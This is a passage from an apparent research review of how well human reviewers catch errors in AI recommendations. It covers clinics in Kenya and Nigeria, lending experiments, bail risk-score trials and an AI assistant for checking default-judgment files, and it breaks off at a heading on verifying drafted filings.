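When doctors could not see the software's wrong suggestion, their first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 cases, or 40%. When they could see it, their first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases, or 57%. The difference looks like overreliance but could be due to chance (P = 0.09). The 40% rate suggests that around 21 of the 29 matches would have happened anyway, because the same cases misled both the doctor and the software. Counting all 29 as automation bias would therefore greatly exaggerate the problem.

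The benefit came mostly from hard cases. Accuracy with the software was 43.9 points higher in the most difficult quarter of cases and 7.7 points lower in the easiest quarter. The researchers ranked the cases by how well unaided doctors had done on them, so luck probably exaggerates both figures. Still, it makes sense that a doctor who already has the right answer can gain little from a suggestion and may switch to a wrong answer because of it.

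### Why average benefit and poor error-catching can both be true

When the copilot's suggestion was right, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 82% of cases if they could see it and 64% if they couldn't, a rise of about 18 points. When the suggestion was wrong, the rise was about 16 points. The samples are small and the figures unadjusted, but they provide no evidence that the doctors could tell good suggestions from bad ones. The doctors benefited on average because the suggestions were right more often than wrong.

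An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a clinician sees 1,000 patients and an AI gives the right diagnosis for 900 of them.

| Who decides | Right diagnoses where the AI is right (900 patients) | Right diagnoses where the AI is wrong (100 patients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 700 | 50 | 750 |
| Clinician with AI advice | 800 | 20 | 820 |
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |

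With the advice, the clinician fixes 100 of their own mistakes but is misled in 30 cases they would have got right, a net gain of 70 correct diagnoses. The clinician catches only 20 of the AI's 100 errors, so the better total hides poor error-catching, as it did with Skitka's students at the flight console.

The two results come from different comparisons. Advice helps if the clinician does better with it than without it, but the clinician is a good safeguard only if the two together do better than the AI alone. By that standard this clinician does harm, since the AI alone would have been right 900 times. In the kidney trial, too, the advice helped the doctors, but the doctors did not improve on GPT-5.

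The benefit also depends on how often the AI is right. In the example, correct advice leads to about 11 more right diagnoses per 100 patients, and wrong advice leads to 30 fewer. If the clinician keeps responding in the same way, the benefit disappears once about 27% of the advice is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their later suggestions wrong, and the group given flawed advice in Pakistan saw errors in half of its cases. Experiments like these measure the harm from each wrong suggestion, but a hospital also needs to know how often its tool is wrong to work out the overall effect.

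The gains and losses also fall on different patients. Even if the average improves, the 30 people with a newly wrong diagnosis would have been better off if their clinician had never seen the advice.

### Errors caught and introduced in real clinics

The Kenyan records allow a rough count of both effects on real patients. The reviewing physicians judged that the AI had given actively harmful advice in 115 of the 1,469 consultations. According to the records, the clinical officers did not act on this advice in 48 of the 115 consultations (42%), partly adopted it in 42 and fully adopted it in 25.

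The officers' own first notes also raised a safety concern in 547 consultations. After the AI's advice, the risk was gone in 67 of these and smaller in another 51. By this count, the advice made 118 consultations safer and 67 less safe, although the reviewers did not weigh one patient's benefit against another's harm. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

Agweyu and colleagues point out that officers took up 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Much of both figures could be explained by officers' tendency to leave their plans unchanged, rather than a preference for bad advice. Officers made no changes in 62% of all the consultations. When the researchers reviewed the cases flagged as major concerns, many turned out to be matters of judgement, and most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a mistake already in the officer's notes. An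 officer "adopts" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually requires a change of plan. The study also had no comparison group, and officers may have pressed the button more often for difficult patients.

Penda has since tested newer versions of the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) found that clinicians with access to it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. In a later randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. This version ran automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

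Reviewers rated officers' diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate when the officers had the AI tool, but patients' outcomes did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate instead favored AI, with about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. Because treatment failed so rarely in both groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

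The trial also shows that officers in these clinics neglected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert, the most serious warning. They rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts considered their response justified in only 284. Even if all the responses to the other 82 outputs were unjustified, more than 600 of the 716 unjustified responses were to good advice.

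*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nigeria, is less encouraging about the quality of AI advice and people's ability to tell good advice from bad. Community health workers at two clinics drafted care plans for 660 patients, read an AI's feedback and revised the plans. A physician then examined and treated each patient independently. For the main comparison, the physicians rated the original and revised plans, unlabelled and in random order.

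The AI made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. On tests and prescriptions, these were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's decisions as towards them. The health workers followed around a third of the recommendations but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. They reported an AI error in 0.5% of visits. Having to explain each error on the form may have discouraged reporting, since 10 of the 18 who answered a question about errors at the end of the study agreed that the AI had made some.

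After 95% of visits, the health workers said the tool had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement. But when academic physicians read the notes of 59 selected patients without meeting them, they judged the revised plans clearly better. The academics may have been right, because they had more training and much of the disagreement concerned the long-term treatment of high blood pressure. But AI feedback may also make a plan read better without making it suit the patient better. The gains in diagnosis and treatment planning in Kenya were also judged by experts reading records, so they deserve some of the same caution.

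These health workers were judging advice on cases beyond their usual work and said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. Better notes would have solved only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the AI the symptoms the physician had recorded, its feedback improved only enough to close a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

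## Reviewing AI recommendations in lending and investment

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, which should make a loan easier to judge than a health worker's care plan. But it doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so errors in lending are still hard to count. Lenders also have more time for review than some other financial staff. A loan officer may get half an hour with an applicant, far longer than staff have to stop a mistaken trade like Citigroup's in 2022 or to review a fraud or money-laundering alert.

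### What a loan officer adds, and what gets in the way

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, an AI model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve each loan, and on what terms. An officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes, decides, and writes down the reasons. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024.

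Such meetings give officers soft information, meaning facts and impressions that are hard to put into a database. One officer noted that the borrower's son supported the family business and might help repay the loan. Another learned that the borrower's debts had risen mostly because of renovations to the family home, which were now finished.

For each loan, the researchers compared the profit on the officer's terms with the profit they calculated for the AI's terms, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the amount lent. On average, the officers' terms earned 0.21 percentage points more. The difference varied with the loan's circumstances, as these approximate figures show.

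| Circumstances of the loan | Officer's contribution compared with other loans (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Officer noted the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| Officer approved it during the busiest hours | −0.23 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same home town | −1.00 |
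| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

Officers had good reason to worry about falling behind, because the company showed everyone's progress live on a large screen in the meeting room. They approved 41% of the loans while behind.

Chen and colleagues attribute the last row to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better. Another possible explanation is that a borrower with several debts is harder for a person to assess. The researchers also treat an officer's request for documents that the AI has already processed as algorithm aversion. Officers did add less value on those loans, but a careful reviewer would also ask to see the documents.

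Pay can distort judgement too. An officer who earns commission on every loan gains as much from a bad one as from a good one, at least until the borrower defaults. In July 2024 the Zhejiang lender began to evaluate officers by giving equal weight to how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans defaulted. After that, soft information added more value and home-town ties did less damage, but the losses associated with fatigue, algorithm aversion and falling behind colleagues grew.

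Soft information can also introduce prejudice. *Joint Lending, Not Borrowing* found that credit officers were 28% less likely to assess an application correctly when they received soft information such as the applicant's caste. Working in pairs improved their decisions, especially when the two officers came from different castes. *Human–Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women, partly out of simple preference and partly because of their beliefs about women's creditworthiness.

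### The outcomes a lender never sees

A lender doesn't see whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so a loan officer's overrides can look better or worse than they are, depending on whether they change a refusal to an approval or an approval to a refusal.

Suppose a bank's AI recommends approving 800 of 1,000 applicants and refusing the other 200. The officer overrides 50 of the approvals and 50 of the refusals.

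| Override | Right | Wrong | Does the bank find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 50 people the AI would refuse | 40 repay | 10 default | Yes |
| Refuses 50 people the AI would approve | 5 would have defaulted | 45 would have repaid | No |

The officer was right in 45 of the 100 overrides and wrong in 55, but the bank's records show only 40 good overrides and ten bad ones, which makes the officer's judgement look excellent. The bank also doesn't learn how many of the 150 people whom both the AI and the officer refused would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the extra defaults.

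The Zhejiang lender's data have an even wider gap, because Chinese privacy law prevents it from keeping refused applications. The AI had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans that officers approved, but without knowing how many other refusals the officers upheld, nobody can calculate how often they overrode the AI. Chen and colleagues argue that the missing cases don't affect their comparison, since the AI and the officer agreed on them. That is reasonable for comparing the two, but the data still omit any good borrowers whom both refused.

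### The case for automation

The best evidence for letting a machine decide comes from a large US car-loan company. Dealers offer it loans, and it bids for them against other lenders. From 2013, it randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to a human underwriter or an automated system that replaced the underwriter entirely. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the human underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate, both in relative terms. In slides on the same experiment, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) reported a profit of 26.4% for the human underwriters. The machine's profit was 2.7 percentage points higher and its default rate was 1.6 points lower. The machine also charged an interest rate 0.44 points higher, so some of the extra profit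 came from borrowers paying more interest.

People and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the machine did better on riskier and more complex ones, where people have more to consider. This goes against the common view that difficult borrowers most need a human underwriter.

Incentives seem to explain part of the gap. For high-risk borrowers, the company restricted loans above 125% of the car's value, or $12,500 on a $10,000 car. Human underwriters' loans clustered just below that limit, where they could still offer a competitive rate and win the auction. Among loans just under the limit, the machine's loans had a default rate after three years that was eight percentage points lower than that of the underwriters' loans.

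Random assignment makes this strong evidence about replacing people with a machine, but the underwriters worked without the machine's advice, so the experiment doesn't test an officer who reviews the machine's decisions. It also follows only the loans the company made, from about 7% of applications, so it can't show whether people or the machine turned away more good customers.

### The case for human discretion

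*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model's recommendations. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay for goods later. Each month, a model trained to predict late payment gave them a credit score and a recommended credit limit for every customer. The researchers gave a random half of the suppliers a slider for moving the recommendation up or down.

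Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the others did. Afterwards, their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more. The benefit came from very opaque private firms, those with neither public accounts nor any social media presence. For other customers, the extra discretion made no detectable difference to credit risk.

Where suppliers competed for the same customers, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but gained more sales, which may have been a sensible trade. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the model in other ways, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than with none. It was also too short to show how the portfolios performed in the long run.

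*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications together with an algorithm. The evaluators had either limited or rich information, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. Joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone, though the size of the gain differed between the four set-ups.

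Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was usually right and that a few well-chosen corrections produced the gains. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The most useful warning sign was a contradiction among the factors the algorithm highlighted. Showing evaluators those factors hardly changed how often they disagreed, but made their disagreements more accurate (in signal detection terms, sensitivity rose while response bias stayed about the same). Together, the evaluators and the algorithm wrongly refused fewer good borrowers, without a significant rise in risky approvals.

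*1 + 1 > 2?* describes a related experiment that two of the same researchers, Lu and Zhang, ran at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they were given only a large amount of information or only explanations of the machine's output. When they were given both, they achieved a lower default rate than the machine alone. The researchers think the combination prompted evaluators to reconsider details they had overlooked.

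The evidence from LendingClub, a US platform for loans between individuals, is less direct. The platform verified some applicants, including some chosen at random, after its algorithm had assessed them. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) matched verified and unverified borrowers from 2007 to 2020 who had identical credit profiles. Verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates, and adding the size of the human adjustment to the algorithm's rate improved predictions of who would default.

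A higher interest rate can push a borrower into default, so Woo and colleagues used a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding to separate this effect from the risks that reviewers had recognised. They concluded that the reviewers' adjustments mostly reflected those risks. However, the platform did not choose which applicants to verify purely at random, so the result depends on the matching having removed any differences between verified and unverified applicants.

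Woo and colleagues suggest that reviewers processed the same information differently from the algorithm. A simpler possibility is that verification gave reviewers new information, such as a payslip, that the algorithm may not have had. In a statement quoted in PBS's *How to rate the risks of peer to peer lending*, LendingClub said it asked selected applicants to prove their income or employment. Over nine months in 2012, about 60% did so satisfactorily and 10% withdrew. LendingClub removed the requests of the other 30%, who failed to respond fully or to confirm what they had claimed. Because 40% of these applicants never received loans, a study of defaults can't measure how many bad loans the check prevented.

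The Zhejiang lender's headline figure is the most favourable to human review. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and would have earned an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's. But the officers also offered 27% more credit, and the estimate assumes that the money the AI would not have lent would have earned nothing. The officers' terms earned roughly 8.1% per yuan of credit offered, compared with 9.5% for the AI's. The estimate also assumes that borrowers would have been equally likely to default on either set of terms. The officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of loans. The officers may have helped the company by lending more, but these figures are weak evidence that they were good at catching the AI's errors.

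### Why the studies disagree

These studies put people in different jobs, with different information.

| Study | Comparison | What people might know that the model did not | How people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Underwriter alone or machine alone | Little beyond the application | Worse, mainly on complex loans |
| Costello and colleagues | More or less freedom to adjust a model | Their own dealings with the customer | Better on very opaque firms only |
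| Wang and colleagues | Person with algorithm, or either alone | Depended on the set-up | Better together than either alone |
| Woo and colleagues | Loans with or without human verification | Proof of income or employment | Added to the prediction of default |
| Chen and colleagues | Officer's terms or AI's terms | What they learned in the meeting | More profit per loan, less per yuan offered |

Whether reviewers know something useful that the AI doesn't probably matters most. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested the extreme case, in which 150 loan specialists had no such knowledge. Specialists who saw the AI's risk score as a percentage were about two percentage points more accurate than those without AI. A simple signal showing whether the score was above or below 50% added another four points.

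That improvement closed 40% of the gap to the best possible decisions, so specialists with the percentage score had fallen about ten points short of them. Since the specialists had no useful information of their own, they would have done best to follow the AI every time, however careful their judgement was.

The human's task also matters, because a reviewer can add value by correcting a few cases, while an underwriter who replaces the machine has to get every case right. But the reviewer has to check the machine's recommendations rather than simply accept them. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) note in *Crediting Humans* that the European Court of Justice, in its SCHUFA ruling, treated a decision as automated when the person draws strongly on the system's output.

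Whether an override is a mistake also depends on what the organisation rewards. The car-loan underwriters had to win auctions, and the suppliers wanted sales as well as prompt payment, so a study that counts only defaults will record a deliberate risk as an error. Züger and colleagues describe a good credit decision as at least profitable, unlikely to end in default and legal, with fairness as a possible further standard, and the same override can meet one of these standards and fail another.

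Khoei (2026) proposes that lenders keep human underwriters as protection against shocks, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, that are missing from a model's training data. Average results from ordinary years would understate the value of that protection.

A bank deciding whether to keep its reviewers can ask whether they learn anything relevant that the model lacks. If they see only the model's inputs and earn a bonus for volume, the evidence favours automation. The case for review is stronger when officers can speak to the applicant or inspect new documents, and can see why the model reached its answer.

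### Unfairness that one file cannot show

Banks also expect reviewers to stop an AI from discriminating. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do, with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

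The researchers first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they received money and chose how much to return. They used the results to train two kinds of AI. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" version used both, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. The human-resources staff earned more if the person they "hired" did more sums, and the bankers earned more if their "borrower" returned more money. About a third of the participants had no AI, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

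Participants followed the fair and generic AIs equally often, but neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still influenced them. Without AI, they tended to choose women over men. That tendency disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The fair AI did not remove their bias based on nationality, and participants' own preferences affected their choices just as much with AI as without it.

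So the human reviewers neither blocked the discriminatory advice nor reliably passed on the fair advice. This was partly because participants were paid to pick high performers and got nothing for being fair. Most of them would also have earned more by following either AI than they did from their own choices. But employers create similar conflicts, and in later interviews participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair.

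Even a reviewer who cares about fairness may see no sign of bias in an individual file. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, all equally likely to repay, and the AI approves 80% of the men and 70% of the women. It refuses 300 women, 100 more than it would at the men's rate. An officer who opens one of those 300 files sees a plausible refusal, since most of these women would have been refused at the men's rate too.

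A day's work won't reveal the gap in refusal rates between men and women. An officer who reviews ten men and ten women will see, on average, two refused men and three refused women, a difference that easily arises by chance. Across all 2,000 applications, the same ten-percentage-point gap is more than five times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so someone with the full figures could hardly miss it.

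By contrast, the misread income in the bank's loan application is easy to spot in the file but doesn't show up in the approval rates. A bank therefore needs reviewers to catch errors in individual files and a supervisor to look for patterns across them. The supervisor should check overrides as well as the AI's recommendations, since officers can introduce a bias of their own. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends, based on the experiment, that organisations continuously monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions instead of relying on individual overseers.

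A summary figure such as a gap in approval rates doesn't show whether the groups were equally likely to repay. To find out, the bank would need to know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which it can't observe.

### When the customer has the last word

In investment advice, the person who reviews the AI's output may not be the one who makes the final decision. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained an AI that predicted defaults with 73% accuracy on loans not used in its training. They then asked 27 bankers to assess ten loans each from a set of 24 whose outcomes were known. The bankers gave a recommendation, saw the AI's risk estimate and could then revise their answer.

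Giving the banker the final say did not significantly change the accuracy of the advice. The difference was three percentage points in the AI's favour (P = 0.23). The study included so few bankers and loans that it could easily have missed a modest harm or benefit.

Although the bankers were about as accurate as the AI, their final recommendations differed from its own in 30% of cases. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so one side had to be right whenever they differed. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the bankers were right and the AI wrong in about 13 or 14 of every 100 cases, and the reverse in 16 or 17.

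The researchers then gave real customers at two branches advice on ten of the loans. They randomly assigned each customer to receive the AI's advice, the joint advice of a banker working with AI, or the same joint advice presented as coming from a banker alone. For the joint advice, they used the answer the bankers had given most often. The AI's advice and the joint advice were each right for seven of the ten loans.

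Customers followed the joint advice of the banker and the AI more closely than the AI's alone, especially on riskier loans, and earned more as a result. They followed the joint advice about equally closely whether or not they knew that AI was involved. If they had valued the combination, hiding the AI's involvement should have made the advice less persuasive. A further online experiment suggested that people followed the advice because they felt emotional trust in the human adviser, and found no evidence that they expected better advice.

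Keeping a banker involved helps a bank whose customers ignore good automated advice. But the benefit comes from the banker's presence, which would probably make bad advice more persuasive too. Customers also check the AI's advice themselves, and they may do so less carefully after hearing that a banker has already checked it.

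## Reviewing AI output in courts and legal practice

AI predictions about defendants are hard to check because a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns what the defendant would have done if released, just as a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the borrower would have repaid it. Reviewers can check other legal work against records. A court clerk can compare the sum a debt collector demands with the statements in the file, and a lawyer can look up a cited case in about a minute. Reviewers still miss these errors, sometimes because they have too little time or never look.

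### Predicting what a defendant will do

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the person until the case is resolved, and on what terms. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points system meant to inform that decision. It scores the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6, using their age and eight facts about their criminal history. It also flags a raised risk of violence. Each area sets its own formula for turning the scores into a recommendation.

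The first randomised trial of the PSA in real courtrooms took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA if the case number ended in an even digit and withheld it otherwise (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The judge could require cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to go free, or accept a "signature bond", a signed promise to return. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record.

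The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below come from counts that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave in an early version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| PSA's recommendation | Judge's decision matched it without seeing it | Judge's decision matched it after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
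| All cases | 69.9% | 75.5% |

*Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that judges followed the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time. But decisions matched the recommendations about that often when judges had not seen them, so most of the agreement was not caused by the PSA. Seeing the recommendations raised agreement by about six percentage points. Judges who saw them still rejected almost half of those for cash bail.

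### Measuring accuracy when some outcomes are invisible

A judge deciding on bail can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime or by demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. As with loans, only the first mistake shows up in the records. A person in jail can't miss a court date or commit a crime on the street, and a person who pays bail may behave differently because of the money at stake.

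A randomised trial avoids part of this problem. Suppose judges handle 1,000 cases without the PSA and 1,000 with it, and release 750 people in each group. Police later rearrest 180 of those released without the PSA and 160 of those released with it. Because cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit a crime if released. The judges with the PSA must have demanded bail from 20 more of these people. Since they set bail equally often, they must also have demanded it from 20 fewer people who would not have committed a crime. They made 40 fewer mistakes, although the total in either group remains unknown.

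In the published version of their paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reasoning and found that judges with the PSA made neither kind of mistake significantly less often, whether the defendants were men or women, white or non-white. The judges also did not reliably choose the right recommendations to override.

Judging the PSA by itself is harder, because it never decided a case alone. When the PSA would have released someone but the judge demanded bail, the data can't show how that person would have behaved if released without it. These cases were only 7 to 9% of the total, few enough to calculate useful best and worst possible results for the PSA. Even allowing for this uncertainty, following the PSA every time would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did.

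Whether that makes the judge better overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The judge was clearly preferable if one unnecessary bail decision does at least 1.78 times as much harm as a release that ends in a new crime. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, neither the judge nor the PSA was clearly preferable. The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model now several generations old, on the same facts about each defendant. It was harsher than the judge too, but this is weak evidence of what a current model would do with the full file.

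The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), found that the PSA shifted decisions modestly. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group went on to new criminal activity, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates and days in jail did not change significantly either.

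The report gives two likely reasons. The scores separated risky defendants from safe ones poorly, and bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. Weak scores could explain both why crime did not fall and why judges got no better at identifying people who would commit a crime if released. Bail's small effect could explain only the first result, because the judges' accuracy doesn't depend on whether bail would stop those people.

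### Why judges override so often

Judges in Utah also disagreed with the PSA, but in the opposite direction. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyse a second trial, with 9,855 cases in four counties. In 52.7% of the cases where judges did not see the PSA, they demanded cash bail when it would have recommended release. Where judges did see it, the figure was 46.1%. The PSA recommended release in about 64% of the cases where judges saw it, so they rejected that recommendation about seven times in ten.

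The Utah judges overrode the PSA far more often than the judges in Wisconsin did, even though they held no hearings and worked only from files. Courts' own habits about bail, which a printed score shifts only a little, are therefore a likelier explanation for overrides than what judges learn in the courtroom. Judges may also disagree with the value judgments built into the recommendations. Someone who thinks an unnecessary night in jail is a minor harm will reject many release recommendations without disputing the risk scores. Whether the PSA improved decisions also depends on such values, so the Utah researchers could not give a simple answer. The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the recommendation.

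*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a US city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges chose their overrides no better than chance would have. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The sample had only 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, so the better group was about six people. Those judges were less likely to release defendants when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. The evidence is tentative because the group is so small, but it fits the finding from lending that extra information helps only reviewers who can tell which parts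 of it matter.

The Wisconsin judges seem to have done much better than these, since the algorithm there would have set more unnecessary bail. Part of the difference may come from where each place draws the line between release and bail. The Wisconsin formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%, so a more lenient formula using the same scores might have done better against the judges. A different algorithm might do better still. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which a machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The real judges in those data released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The simulation had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, so its figures are less reliable than those from a trial.

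Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that a risk score used in sentencing in Virginia influenced judges less over time, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report. If the judges had been growing complacent, they would have followed it more. They tended to depart from its advice in ways that lengthened sentences for Black defendants, so relying less on the score did not necessarily make sentencing fairer.

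Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a much larger effect elsewhere. Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. One possible reason is that judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if an algorithm recommended it. A judge could respond this way without believing the score, so this differs from automation bias, though it could let just as many errors through.

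These results suggest that judges more often err by overriding risk scores indiscriminately than by accepting them blindly. In signal detection terms, they object readily but with little sensitivity. Judges may differ from the medical students who followed faulty prescribing alerts because they already have firm views on bail and a risk score is not presented as the right answer. But a high override rate does not rule out automation bias, because a judge who rejects half of all recommendations may still accept ones that are wrong.

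### Checking documents against legal requirements

When someone sued over a debt never responds, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. In Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases. Usually no opponent is there to point out a defect in the claim, so the court's own check matters more.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates from staffing figures that the court's attorneys have about four minutes per case for that check. In that time they must verify more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages about 55 pages.

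The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys up old debts. In 4%, they found a major defect, such as an expired time limit or missing evidence, that should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to correct before judgment. Part of the sample was drawn from requests for default judgment. The court had rejected none of these on the grounds the audit covered, although six had a defect serious enough to rule out judgment. The audit took about 14 minutes per case, so lack of time probably explains some of what the court missed.

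To help with this work, the team built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. For each requirement, the assistant searches the file for relevant pages, extracts quotations and tables, and confirms that they appear in the documents. It then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and shows the evidence, but the attorney makes the decision.

The researchers tested this arrangement with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. Some students worked alone and others with the assistant, and the researchers compared 204 case evaluations from each group. The table shows how often each group was right, and its last row averages the other rows.

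| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
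| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| Average | 88.4% | 93.7% | 92.7% |

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement than students working alone. That is a little over four minutes for all seven requirements, roughly the court's actual pace, compared with almost six minutes without the assistant. The assistant saved the most time on requirements that required searching many pages for one fact, where confirming a quotation is much quicker than finding it.

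The students also did slightly better than the assistant alone, which is rare in the studies of doctors and lenders. But the margin was only about one percentage point, and the researchers did not show that it was more than chance. They report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so the small margin implies that the students also changed some of its correct answers to wrong ones. The assistant was wrong on about 7.3% of requirements. If the students had caught half of those errors and changed nothing else, about 3.7% of requirements would have remained wrong. In fact 6.3% were wrong, so the students must have overturned roughly 3% of the correct recommendations, or more if they caught more than half of the wrong ones.

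The students also missed some errors because of the assistant. For most requirements, there were a few cases in which the assistant was wrong and a student using it accepted the mistake, while a student working alone got the answer right. Worledge and colleagues call this over-reliance and found that the students lost less from it than they gained from correct recommendations.

The average accuracy is a poor measure of the errors that matter most to defendants, because serious defects were rare. Only 11 of the 204 evaluations in each group involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Students working alone rejected eight of these, and students with the assistant rejected nine. The improvement was clearer on claims without a blocking defect, which students had been too quick to reject. They accepted 82% of these when working alone and 91% with the assistant. The court in Los Angeles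 has the opposite problem of rejecting almost nothing, so the study can't show how many more bad claims its attorneys would stop with the assistant.

The benefit could be larger in court, because even the students working alone had a checklist and more than twice the court's time, both of which probably helped them find defects that busy attorneys miss. It could also be smaller, because attorneys who have handled hundreds of these cases may have less to gain, and people who use the assistant every day for months may stop opening the evidence. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which should help show how reliance changes over time.

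### Verifying a drafted filing

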